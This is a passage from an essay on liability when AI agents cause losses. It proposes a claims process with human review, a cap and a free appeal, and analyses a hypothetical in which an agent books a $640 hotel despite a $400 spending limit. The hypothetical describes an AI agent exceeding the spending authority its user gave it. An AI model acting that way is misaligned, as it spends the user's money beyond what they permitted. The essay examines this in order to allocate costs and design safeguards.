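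3. **The evidence itself.** The notice includes both snapshots, the tool call and a breakdown of the sum. Administration fees cover only actual costs and never exceed the loss.
4. **A human decision before any money moves.** A person checks that the damage is new, that this agent caused it, and that the user ordered the step or was careless. If the user did neither, the claim goes to the provider.
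5. **A cap.** For consumers, $500 per incident seems a sensible starting point, because it matches Turo's Standard plan and covers most small losses. A site that wants more has to go to court.
6. **An independent appeal.** The user can appeal without paying, to someone whom the site cannot dismiss for ruling against it.

British parking companies already pay for an appeals service, POPLA, that is free for motorists, so the last step is realistic for small sums. An appeals body funded by an industry may still favour that industry. Publishing how often users win would help outsiders judge whether it does.

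The money should go to the displaced customer, because a site that keeps it has a reason to find more damage. The cap should limit only the charge, so that customer can still sue for a larger loss.

The strongest objection is cost. A 15-minute review at $40 an hour adds $10 to a £15 dispute, and an appeal might add several times that. For very small losses, the site or the provider would often do better to compensate the victim without charging anybody. That is acceptable, because a charge is probably not worth making if deciding it fairly costs more than it recovers.

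### A $640 booking with a $400 limit

The same approach also works when a user wants money from the provider. The hotel did nothing wrong in this example, so it keeps its $640 under every rule. The outcomes depend on whether the user can still use the room. In the table, a usable room is assumed to be worth $400 to the user, and a room for the wrong dates is assumed to be worth nothing.

| Rule | User pays | Provider pays | Usable room | Useless room |
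|---|---|---|---|---|
| User pays all | $640 | $0 | User loses $240 | User loses $640 |
| Provider pays the excess | $400 | $240 | User breaks even | User loses $400 |
| Provider pays all | $0 | $640 | User gains $400 | User breaks even |

The provider has little financial reason to enforce spending limits, apart from its reputation, if the user has to pay for everything. But if the provider has to pay for everything, the user stays for free when the room is usable, and some people might be tempted to set limits they hope the agent will break.

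The rules also affect which safeguards are worth building. If one booking in 1,000 goes wrong in this way, the mistakes cost the provider an average of 24 cents per booking if it pays only the excess and 64 cents if it pays the full $640. A price check that prevents all these mistakes is worth building under both rules if it costs 10 cents per booking. If it costs 40 cents, it saves the provider money only under the full-payment rule, and when the room is usable, the provider would be spending 40 cents to avoid an average loss of 24 cents.

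The fairest result is for the provider to pay the $240 if the user takes the room, and the full $640 if the agent's mistake made the room useless. If the user approved a screen that clearly showed $640, the user should pay all of it. If the booking was refundable and the user ignored a timely warning, the provider should not have to cover what cancelling would have saved.

This assumes that the limit was clear. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than expected. Without a recorded limit, nobody can calculate an excess, so the user would have to argue that the price was unreasonable for the request. A numerical limit can also be ambiguous. If the user wrote "under $400" and the agent booked two nights at $320 each, it may have read the limit as a nightly rate. A human reviewer would need to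 see the user's original words and earlier bookings. If both readings are still plausible, the provider should pay the $240 excess, because its agent could have asked which the user meant before making a booking that nobody could cancel.
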